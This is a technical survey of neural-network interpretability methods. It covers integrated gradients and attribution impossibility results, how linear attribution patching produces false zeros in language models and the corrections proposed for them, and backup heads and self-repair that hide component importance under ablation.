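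Both facts can hold because the scores on the flat part are large but have opposite signs. An output can be flat along a path and still have nonzero derivatives with respect to individual inputs. If y = x₁ − x₂ and both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, y stays at 0, but x₁ receives a score of 1 and x₂ a score of −1.

Miglani and colleagues found that keeping only the first part of the path improved the results. The gap between the results of removing the highest-scoring pixels first and removing the lowest-scoring pixels first was 0.284 for the first part alone, 0.249 for the full path and 0.157 for the flat part. Scores from the first part also changed less when they added slight noise to the image. They recommend plotting the output along the path before trusting the total.

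Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, weight each gradient by how fast the output is changing along the path at that point:

IDGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ) × (∂F/∂α) dα.

On standard tests with three image classifiers, this outperformed integrated gradients, the truncated version and two methods with curved paths. But with the weighting, the scores are no longer complete. In the one-ReLU network, ∂F/∂α is 2 on the first half of the path, so the score is 2 × 1/2 × 1 × 2 = 2, while the output rises by only 1. For y = x₁ − x₂, ∂F/∂α is zero along the whole path, so both inputs get a score of zero, even though setting either one back to 0 would change the output by 1. Walker and colleagues require a path method to ignore every point where the output isn't changing along the path, which treats opposing effects that cancel as if they didn't exist.

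Researchers are still working on the problem. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (November 2026) proposes another way of weighting the gradients and lists more than a dozen earlier modifications of the method.

### Impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that any complete and linear method can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, if the class of possible models is moderately rich. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

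Completeness can discard the relevant information even when there is only one variable. The functions x/2, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and min(x, 3 − x) all go from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, so x must receive a score of 1 in each. Their slopes at x = 2 are 1/2, 0 and −1, so the score doesn't show whether raising x slightly would raise the output, leave it unchanged or lower it. Evaluating each function at x = 2.1 would show this. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of approach, in which one defines the task concretely and then evaluates the model repeatedly.

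*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. When features are strongly correlated, training can produce equally good models that rely on different ones. If one model relies more on feature A and another on feature B, a faithful ranking must put A first for one and B first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking must order every pair, so it can't leave A and B tied. The proof is four lines long, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. The theorem matters for claims about which features are important for a task in general. It doesn't prevent us from finding out whether a particular unit matters in one fixed network, where stability across models isn't required.

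Sarpong and Commey compared six methods on four tasks and report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that much of this disagreement reflects differences in what the methods measure rather than conflicting results about the model, because the methods use different baselines, paths and ways of removing a feature.

### In defence of plain gradients

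The same argument can defend the gradient, which on this view correctly measures sensitivity and is misleading only when read as a measure of importance. At x = 2, the one-ReLU network's gradient is correctly zero, because small changes to x have no effect there. Integrated gradients also correctly gives 1, because moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. The gradient violates the sensitivity axiom only because the axiom requires a comparison with a baseline, which a gradient is not designed to make. Even Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who deny that gradients capture causal influence, grant that they show how much perturbing an input would affect the output.

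Sometimes people need to know local sensitivity. Suppose a loan model's score rises with income up to 50,000 dollars and is flat above that. If an applicant who earns 60,000 dollars asks whether a small raise would help, the right answer is no. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero would give income a large positive attribution, which the applicant could easily misread as advice to earn more. Sarpong and Commey list a similar error in published work, the claim that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of the feature's attribution.

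The defence covers only the true derivative, since rounding can make software return zero where the slope is not zero. It also does not justify the common use of saliency maps. Simonyan and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the derivative to find out which ones had influenced the class score, but a zero derivative does not show whether a pixel had any influence. If the same applicant asks whether income helped to get the loan approved, the zero gradient does not answer the question. Running the model again with an income of 20,000 would show whether earning 60,000 instead made the difference.

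## False zeros when patching effects are estimated in language models

A language model has so many internal components that rerunning it once for each often takes too much compute, so researchers use gradients to estimate the results. Several teams have also done the reruns for comparison, so we can check how often a component with a near-zero estimate actually has a large effect.

### Activation patching and its linear estimate

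Activation patching needs two prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used a "clean" prompt that gives the city Barcelona and asks for its country, and a second prompt that does the same for Beijing. They ran the model on the clean prompt but replaced one component's activation n with its value from the other prompt. The effect of this patch is

effect(n) = L(clean prompt, do(n = n_other)) − L(clean prompt),

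where L is a number calculated from the output, such as the negative log-probability of "Spain".

Measuring every effect takes one run per component, and the same neuron counts as a separate component at each token. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. A study that averages over many prompt pairs has to repeat these runs for each pair.

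Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces the reruns with a linear estimate:

estimate(n) = (n_other − n_clean) · ∂L/∂n,

where the derivative comes from the clean prompt. If the activation is a list of numbers, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. One forward pass on each prompt supplies the activations, and one backward pass supplies the derivatives, so three passes are enough to score every component.

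The estimate is correctly zero when the activation is the same on both prompts. It is also zero when the gradient is zero or the products for the separate entries add up to zero, but in those cases the measured effect may be large. In the veto network, where a hidden unit switches off the output when it fires, the estimate is a false zero if the clean input is x = 2 and twice the measured effect if the clean input is x = 0.

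Researchers commonly use attribution patching to rank components, then measure the effects of only the top-ranked ones. This reveals overestimates but not false zeros. Kramár and colleagues therefore concentrate on false negatives, components with large effects but small estimates.

### Saturated attention

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. It then compares the token's query with its own key and the key of each earlier token. Each comparison gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The weights determine how much information the head takes from each token.

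If only one key changes, that token's attention weight is a sigmoid of its score plus a constant. Suppose this sum is 10 on the clean prompt, and patching the key lowers it to −2. The attention weight falls from 0.99995 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The sigmoid's slope at 10 is only 0.000045, so the linear estimate of this change is −12 × 0.000045 = −0.0005, about 1,600 times too small.

Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model. In many of these cases, patching the component changed an attention weight substantially, as we would expect from saturation.

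Their remedy is to recalculate the attention weights w exactly with the patched query or key, and to use a linear estimate only for the rest of the network:

estimate = (w_patched − w_clean) · ∂L/∂w.

In the example, the change in the weight is now exactly −0.88. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all the queries and keys together. It doesn't repeat the whole softmax calculation for each key, because changing one token's score multiplies all the other tokens' weights by the same factor.

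### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

Each component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, a running total that feeds into both later layers and the model's final output. A component can therefore affect the final output directly, and also indirectly by changing what later layers do.

Suppose a patch has a direct effect of 3 and an indirect effect of −2.5, for a total of 0.5. If the linear approximation gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a fifth, it estimates the total as 3 − 3 = 0, so a moderate error in one part hides the whole effect. The gradient of 3x − ReLU(3x) at x = 1 is also zero because the contributions of two paths cancel.

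Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, runs the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides the sum by one less than the number of layers. In a 24-layer model where the indirect effect passes through a single later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 3, while blocking any other gives 0. The final score is 3/23, or 0.13. This is well below the true effect of 0.5, but it may be enough to rank the component among those that researchers check.

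Some evidence suggests that cancellation caused the false negatives. Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three neurons that GradDrop helped most. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with a direct effect, so other paths must have offset most of their direct effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

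### How many important components the search missed

*AtP* was the first systematic study of attribution patching and its alternatives. Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest measured effects. Attribution patching needed fewer than every alternative they tried, including methods that patched random subsets or fixed blocks of components and then narrowed the search.

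Combining the two remedies, a method called AtP\*, improved the search further. For attention components in Pythia-12B, both remedies reduced the number of false negatives, and most of the improvement came from recalculating the softmax. Few large false negatives remained, judging by how much less compute a method needed when it had to find only 90% of the most important components. The estimates were only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text.

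GradDrop helped less over a whole set of prompts, because cancellation tended to depend on the particular prompt pair. For a single pair, Kramár and colleagues recommend both GradDrop and the softmax correction. For many pairs, they recommend the softmax correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They also average the absolute values of the estimates, so that positive and negative effects on different prompts don't cancel.

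These results concern ranks, not the size of the estimates. Both remedies may still miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues also propose a sampling test to look for them. They judge importance by the measured patching effect, which can itself be zero for a component that plays a causal role.

In the indirect object identification task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" and should continue with "Jessica". AtP\* did notably worse on this task when Kramár and colleagues started from the other prompt and patched in clean activations. The veto network shows that the starting point can matter, but the researchers had no satisfactory explanation for this result.

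### Taking the gradient after the activation function

For a neuron, replacing the pre-activation with its value from another prompt has the same effect as replacing the activation, but the linear estimates of that effect can differ. In the network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the pre-activation is −1 at x = 2 and 1 at x = 0. At x = 2, the output's derivative with respect to the pre-activation is zero, so the estimated effect of patching it from −1 to 1 is also zero. The derivative with respect to the activation h is −1, and patching changes h from 0 to 1, so that estimate is −1, which matches the true effect.

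Kramár and colleagues take the gradient after the activation function for this reason. Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the difference this makes in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. The median relative error was 35% for pre-activations and 4% for activations in Pythia-410M, and 35% and 6% in Pythia-2.8B. Using the activation avoids many false zeros without extra computation, but it doesn't help if the saturation comes later in the network. In the veto network at x = 2, for example, the gradient with respect to the activation is zero.

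### Changing the gradient itself

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the derivative with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older attribution method. To compute it, the backward pass treats some quantities as constants. GELU, for example, multiplies its input z by a probability, Φ(z). RelP holds Φ(z) constant, so its coefficient for GELU is Φ(z) instead of the true slope. At z ≈ −0.75, where the slope is zero, the coefficient is 0.23, so the backward pass still carries a signal through the unit.

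Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with measured effects on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. For the outputs of MLP layers (the layers that contain the neurons) in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass.

The correlation of 0.006 shows that the plain estimates were almost useless there, but not that they were too close to zero, since a few very large overestimates could also produce it. The correlation is also for the outputs of whole layers, and patching a whole layer usually makes a larger and less linear change than patching one neuron. Kramár and colleagues had already advised caution about using attribution patching on such large components.

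RelP also treats attention weights as constants. Queries and keys affect the output only through those weights, so RelP gives every query and key a score of exactly zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, where this problem doesn't arise. Recalculating the softmax is the better remedy for queries and keys.

GIM, a method that Joakim Edin and colleagues developed, changes the backward pass through softmax in a different way. Zhang and Wang describe it as removing a term that leads to systematic underestimation. They found that, for the five attention heads with the largest measured effects, GIM had a larger error than attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, GIM's error was 55% of the range of measured effects, compared with 18% for attribution patching.

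In another of Zhang and Wang's tests, which covered attention heads in Pythia-410M more broadly, GIM had an error of 2.6%, compared with 4.4% for attribution patching. Zhang and Wang add that GIM was designed to find connections that make up a faithful circuit, not to estimate each component's separate effect. The error on the top five heads matters more for detecting large false zeros, because the overall error can fall while an important head still has a score near zero. If the goal is a small circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour, there is more reason to judge GIM by how well its circuits perform.

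### Averaging gradients along a path

Attribution patching can also score the connections, or edges, between components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the derivative of L with respect to the receiving component's input. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the derivative over several points between the two prompts' activations, as in integrated gradients.

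Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, examined one edge in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. The gradient was almost zero at the clean activation but not at the corrupted one, so EAP underestimated the edge's effect. The gradient was also close to zero over roughly the first and last fifths of the straight path used by EAP-IG. They propose a path that adapts to the model instead. Each step moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the corrupted activation.

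To test the scores, they kept the highest-scoring edges and replaced the activations on all the others with activations from the corrupted prompt. They then measured how much of the model's original performance remained. With 97.5% of the edges in GPT-2 Small removed this way, the results were as follows.

| Method | Indirect object: performance kept | Indirect object: time | Greater-Than: performance kept | Greater-Than: time |
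|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a sentence about a period of years and should choose an end year later than the start year. All three methods did well on this task, so EAP's weaknesses mattered much less here than on the other task.

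The better circuits are indirect evidence about false zeros, because a circuit can improve when a method avoids overestimates or when it finds neglected edges. Zhang, Dong and colleagues illustrate saturation with a single edge. If only one component changes, completeness guarantees that the exact integral along the straight path equals the measured patching effect, even if part of the path is flat. Errors arise when the integral is approximated with too few points, or when all the activations change together and the score mixes their effects.

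EAP-GP estimates a patching effect by multiplying the average gradient along a curved path by the straight-line difference between the two activations. This product is not the integral along the curve, so it may differ from the measured effect even with many steps. Four or five steps gave good circuits, and adding more sometimes made them worse.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang keep the original gradient and add a term for curvature. If patching changes an activation a by δ, then

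effect = ∇L · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. The middle term describes how the slope begins to change in the direction of the patch. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of L with respect to the entries of a. An algorithm can calculate Hδ without writing out the Hessian, using about three times as much compute as the original estimate.

In GPT-2 Small, attention head L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4) helps the model detect repeated tokens in the indirect-object task. Its measured effect was 0.765, the 7th largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 heads would have missed it. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and moved the head up to 12th. On this task, the correction also raised the share of the true top 15 heads that appeared in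 the estimated top 15 from 93% to 100%.

To decide where a correction is worthwhile, Zhang and Wang calculate a reliability score,

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimate|,

which compares the correction with the original estimate. A larger R means that the original estimate is less reliable. For L4H11, R was 1.32, well above their suggested threshold of 0.3. In a test on 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. If the estimate is exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so Zhang and Wang treat R as infinite and flag the component.

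The correction can increase the error when a patch changes an activation a lot. For Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, it raised the error on the five most important heads from 22% to 47%. Zhang and Wang therefore divide large patches into several smaller steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at each one. Five steps reduced the error to 18%. For GPT-2 on the same task, the error was 18% without correction, 12% with a single step and 3% with five.

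### The correction in a flat region

If a function is exactly flat around the starting point, its slope and curvature are both zero there. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), patching x from 2 to 0 (δ = −2) lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the first-order and second-order estimates of the change are both 0. The reliability score flags the component only because of the rule for zero estimates, and the correction then adds nothing.

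If we divide the patch into five steps, we calculate the derivative at x = 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The slope is 0 at the first three points and 1 at the last two. Each step changes x by −0.4, so the estimate is 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8.

The table below compares this case with the earlier attention-weight example. Both are worked examples, not results from Zhang and Wang's experiments.

| Calculation | One-ReLU network, x from 2 to 0 | Attention weight, score from 10 to −2 |
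|---|---|---|
| True change | −1 | −0.88 |
| First-order estimate | 0 | −0.0005 |
| Second-order estimate | 0 | −0.0038 |
| Second-order estimate in five steps | −0.8 | −1.01 |
| Recalculating the ReLU or softmax exactly | −1 | −0.88 |

A sigmoid is never exactly flat, so the second-order correction does increase the estimate for the attention weight, but the estimate is still about 230 times too small. Using five steps works much better in both cases because some of the steps start outside the flat part.

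Zhang and Wang's theory assumes that L is twice continuously differentiable along the patch and that its curvature doesn't change too quickly. GELU, SiLU and softmax are smooth enough for this, but ReLU is not when a patch crosses its corner. Under these assumptions, the bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps, so using five times as many steps makes it 25 times smaller. In the one-ReLU network, going from 5 steps to 25 changes the estimate from −0.8 to −0.96, which makes the error only five times smaller.

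Even where the assumption holds, the error can be large if the curvature changes quickly, as it does for the attention weight. Zhang and Wang estimated how quickly the curvature changes in two models with smooth activation functions and compared the resulting error bound with the actual errors. The bound held in 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, and the violations in GPT-2 were concentrated in the first layer.

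### Is the error local or downstream?

Kramár and colleagues trace many false negatives to the softmax that immediately follows a query or key. Zhang and Wang argue that correcting a local nonlinearity is not enough, because most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the network responds downstream of the patch. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750%.

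This comparison is less decisive than it looks. For a neuron with pre-activation z and activation h = f(z), the chain rule gives

∂²L/∂z² = (∂L/∂h) f″(z) + (∂²L/∂h²) f′(z)².

The first term on the right comes from the curvature of the activation function, and the second from the curvature of the network after it. Zhang and Wang describe the local correction as ½f″(z)δ², which leaves out the factor ∂L/∂h. If raising the activation by 1 changes L by 0.01, their formula gives an estimate of the local contribution that is 100 times too large. The formula's failure therefore doesn't show that the local contribution is unimportant.

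The paper's own measurements suggest that the activation function is an important source of error for neurons. In Pythia-410M, the error was 35% for pre-activations and 4% for activations, although the later layers are the same in both cases. If those layers caused most of the error, taking the gradient after the activation function would have made little difference.

Zhang and Wang's explanation is more convincing for the outputs of attention heads, because those outputs enter the residual stream without first passing through a softmax or activation function. Their second-order correction reduced the error on attention heads by 72% to 90% across four models. The main source of error therefore seems to depend on the component. For queries, keys and pre-activations, it is often the next operation, while for head outputs the error must come from further downstream.

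Zhang and Wang also report that their correction outperformed AtP\* on attention heads in Pythia-410M, with an error of 1.0% instead of 2.9%. However, they had to write their own version of AtP\*, and it may differ from the original. They describe its GradDrop step as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas Kramár and colleagues' GradDrop blocks gradients through one layer at a time. The result may therefore be weak evidence about the original method.

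### How common large errors are

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) made the most extensive measurements of neurons in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They patched all 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B on three tasks and compared the effects with the estimates from plain attribution patching. The errors added up to only 1.4% to 1.8% of the total size of the effects. The neurons with the largest estimates included nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects in each layer, so large false zeros must have been rare among the most important neurons.

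Although the total error is small, it can include a few serious mistakes. In a preliminary example on GPT-2, Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that four components accounted for 80% of the error.

Attribution patching ranks attention heads less reliably, and its reliability varies with the task. Zhang and Wang report rank correlations (Kendall's τ) from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on recalling facts. If there are no ties, attribution patching put between 68% and 86% of pairs of heads in the right order. In many of these pairs, both heads have tiny effects, so their order hardly matters.

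Whether the most important heads rank near the top matters more. On the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, the five heads with the largest estimates included 70% to 88% of the true top five on average. On factual recall, they included only 31% to 47%. Some of the missing heads may have ranked just below fifth, so they are not necessarily all false zeros. But a researcher who checks only the top five heads for factual recall should expect to miss more than half of the true top five.

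### Learning from a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang measure the exact effects of 256 neurons in each layer and use some of these measurements to correct the estimates for the rest. They choose 192 neurons with large estimates and 64 that span the full range of estimates. They then add the median error among the 64 to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron.

On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. Many errors on the same prompt are in the same direction, so a single shift can slightly improve thousands of estimates, including many near zero.

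The common shift won't correct an isolated false zero, where a neuron's effect is large but its estimate is close to zero, because the median is deliberately insensitive to a few unusually large errors. The method would have to measure that neuron directly. It selects a sample of 64 by dividing the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates and picking eight of the 1,792 neurons in each group. A neuron in the lowest group therefore has only a 1 in 224 chance of being selected.

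A correction can also be learned from errors that recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang, Zheng and Wang made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts for attention heads in two Qwen models, then used each head's average error to correct its average estimate on new prompts. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but increased it by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the indirect-object task.

They attribute this failure to how the method selects heads to measure. It picks the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, and a head's errors when its estimate is large may differ from its usual errors. This also leaves out heads whose estimates are always small. On factual recall, the method measured only 13% to 18% of the heads, and the rest kept their original estimates. If a head has a false zero on all 50 prompts, the method never measures or corrects it.

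## Backup components and unused pathways in trained networks

Activation patching and ablation measure the effect of a real intervention, so they avoid the errors of a linear estimate. But a measured effect of zero doesn't show that a component is idle either. Another component may duplicate its function, or the rest of the network may compensate for its removal.

### Two units that each look idle

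Take a network with the output

y = min(1, 2h₁ + 2h₂), where h₁ = ReLU(x),

and consider two versions of the second unit. In one, it duplicates the first: h₂ = ReLU(x). In the other, it is a backup that the first unit holds down: h₂ = ReLU(x − 2h₁).

| At x = 1 | Duplicate | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of h₁ and h₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Output's sensitivity to h₁ and to h₂ | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
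| Output after ablating h₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Output after ablating h₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Output after ablating both | 0 | 0 |
| Output after ablating h₁ with h₂ frozen at its original activation | 1 | 0 |

In both versions, each unit has a zero gradient and ablating it alone changes nothing, but ablating both removes the output. The joint ablation shows that the units matter, but not whether h₂ was already active alongside h₁ or became active only after h₁ was ablated. Freezing h₂ while ablating h₁ distinguishes these cases, as does reading h₂'s activation after ablating h₁, because a duplicate stays at 1 while a backup rises from 0 to 1.

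The effect of a joint ablation is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction, here 0 + 0 + 1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, with a separate interaction term for every pair and every larger group of components. Even the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so researchers need some idea of which groups to test.

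### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the best-known backups in a language model while studying how GPT-2 Small performs the indirect-object task, which is to complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads. Three of them, the name mover heads, attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. To remove a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its activation with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. When they removed the name movers, other heads that did not normally copy the name began to do so. They called these backup name mover heads.

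Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much damage this hides. Their measure was the margin, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Ablating all three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. When they instead froze the backups at their original outputs and ablated the name movers, the margin fell 0.57 further than it had when the backups could respond. The backups' response therefore hid about two thirds of the damage, which a fixed duplicate could not have done.

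Only some of the eight heads are backups in this sense. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's effect with the name movers present and with them ablated. Ablating the name movers increased the effect of L10H2 (head 2 in layer 10) from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. But three others, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, had about the same effect either way, so they contribute alongside the name movers instead of replacing them.

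The same measurements show how much the effect of a group of heads can depend on the rest of the network. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit. The other 118 heads added 1.44 to the margin when the circuit was intact, but subtracted 1.08 when it was ablated.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, output derivative and single-ablation effect as a unit that does nothing. In the backup network above, all three are 0 for h₂ at x = 1, and they would also be 0 for an inactive unit with an outgoing weight of zero, so no score that uses only these quantities can distinguish the two units.

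To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect before and after removing the name movers, then rank heads by how much the effect grows. They scored each ranking by the chance that it puts a random backup above a random other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. In the intact model, single ablation scored 0.603 and the best gradient-based method scored 0.665. Comparing ablation effects before and after the removal scored 0.941. Making the same comparison with gradient estimates scored 0.938, so the earlier methods scored lower mainly because they were applied only to the intact model.

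The method requires a researcher to know which heads to remove first. With other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The ranking agreed with independently measured compensation in eleven of twelve tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### The Hydra effect

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. To measure each layer's importance for the top-ranked token, they used both the layer's direct contribution to the token's logit and the fall in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

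For most prompts and layers, the second number was smaller than the first. It should normally be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output also disrupts the later layers that depend on it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. The compensation was usually partial. Dropout, a training technique that randomly silences units, could not explain it, because the model was trained without dropout.

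Some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top-ranked token, and they lowered it less after the ablation. This restores part of the output without any backup component taking over.

### Does compensation start only after damage?

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found both this kind of relaxation and an effect of normalisation, according to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026). A transformer rescales its residual stream before calculating the logits, so removing one contribution can change the weight of all the others. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

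Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. On their account, the components that seem to repair the damage were already opposing the removed signal, and ablation releases this opposition. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of true and false statements. In each model, one or two neurons, the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the correct verdict. Instead of deleting the core, they moved its activation in steps from its actual value (a dose λ of 1), through a neutral midpoint (0), to its value on the opposite statement (−1). At each dose they measured how much a later unit contributed to the correct verdict. The contribution approximately followed a straight line,

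E = own + γλ,

where own is the unit's contribution at the midpoint and γ is the slope.

Of 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, so they supported the correct verdict more as the core's signal weakened. The response of a unit that switches on only after serious damage would stay flat and then bend. In the backup network above, for example, h₂ stays at 0 until h₁ falls below 0.5. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of a unit's response range, which is evidence against a sharp bend but not against a gentle curve.

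A test of the intact model can miss a unit even if its slope is always present. If own is 2 and γ is −2, the unit contributes 2 − 2 = 0 at a dose of 1 and 2 at a dose of 0. Changing this unit alone would show no effect, although the unit would respond to even a small change in the core. L11H2 in GPT-2 fits this account well, because it goes from harmful to helpful once the name movers are removed. A completely dormant backup would not fit it, but a single ablation is not enough to call either kind of unit idle.

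Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared how much six Pythia models compensated for ablated heads. In each model, they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the correct name in the indirect-object task to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. They then repeated the ablation while freezing selected backup heads, and again while also freezing copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. The table shows how far the margin fell in four of the models.

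| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and copy-suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the ablation slightly raised the margin, so an experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the heads were idle or harmful. About three quarters of the compensation came from weaker copy suppression. In the largest model, about two thirds of the damage reached the output, although freezing the backups still made the margin fall by 0.30 more. The comparison covers one task with templated sentences, so it doesn't show that large models compensate less in general.

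Compensation can also hide damage from compression. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

Normalisation seems to explain only a small part of these results. Ahmad and colleagues attribute to it at most 4.5% of the response they examined. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed in GPT-2, the known backup components kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

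### Mueller on missed causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that most interpretability methods miss overdetermining causes and preempted backups because they change one component at a time and count only those that affect the output as causes. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers will keep missing the kinds stored more redundantly.

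Mueller expects single ablations to reveal the primary component and miss only the backup. In the two-unit network, single ablations miss both, because the backup compensates fully for the loss of the first unit. The name movers in GPT-2 are easier to detect because their backups compensate only partly.

Mueller acknowledges that the evidence for simultaneous redundancy is weaker. As of 2024, nobody had shown it in a large language model. The effects of components with similar roles usually add up, so removing any one of them makes some difference, as with the three GPT-2 heads whose effects did not depend on the name movers. But researchers often discard components whose effects fall below some threshold, and so treat small effects as if they were zero.

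Mueller's second argument is that dependence is not transitive. One unit can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first affecting the output, as in the case of the dog and the bomber. According to Halpern, this cannot happen if the first variable can produce every value of the second and every path from the first to the outcome passes through the second. A single neuron rarely meets both conditions, because the many other neurons in its layer provide alternative paths.

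Mueller illustrates the problem with Pythia-70M. Samuel Marks and colleagues had studied how this model continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3, and found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. Their circuit had nothing leading into this feature. Mueller reran the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new circuit contained features that detect particular numbers in layer 0, sequences of numbers in any order in layer 1, and increasing sequences in layer 2. A second chain of features went from detecting commas to detecting commas in lists of numbers.

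This shows that a search aimed only at the output can omit the steps that produce an important feature. Those steps may still have affected the output, but too weakly for the first search to keep them. Keeping every local dependence, however, can bring in incidental details. Mueller's circuit also included features for a citation format that was common in the dataset, and a circuit with enough such details is hard to understand. Mueller therefore recommends keeping only some local dependences and using more varied data to filter out the incidental ones.

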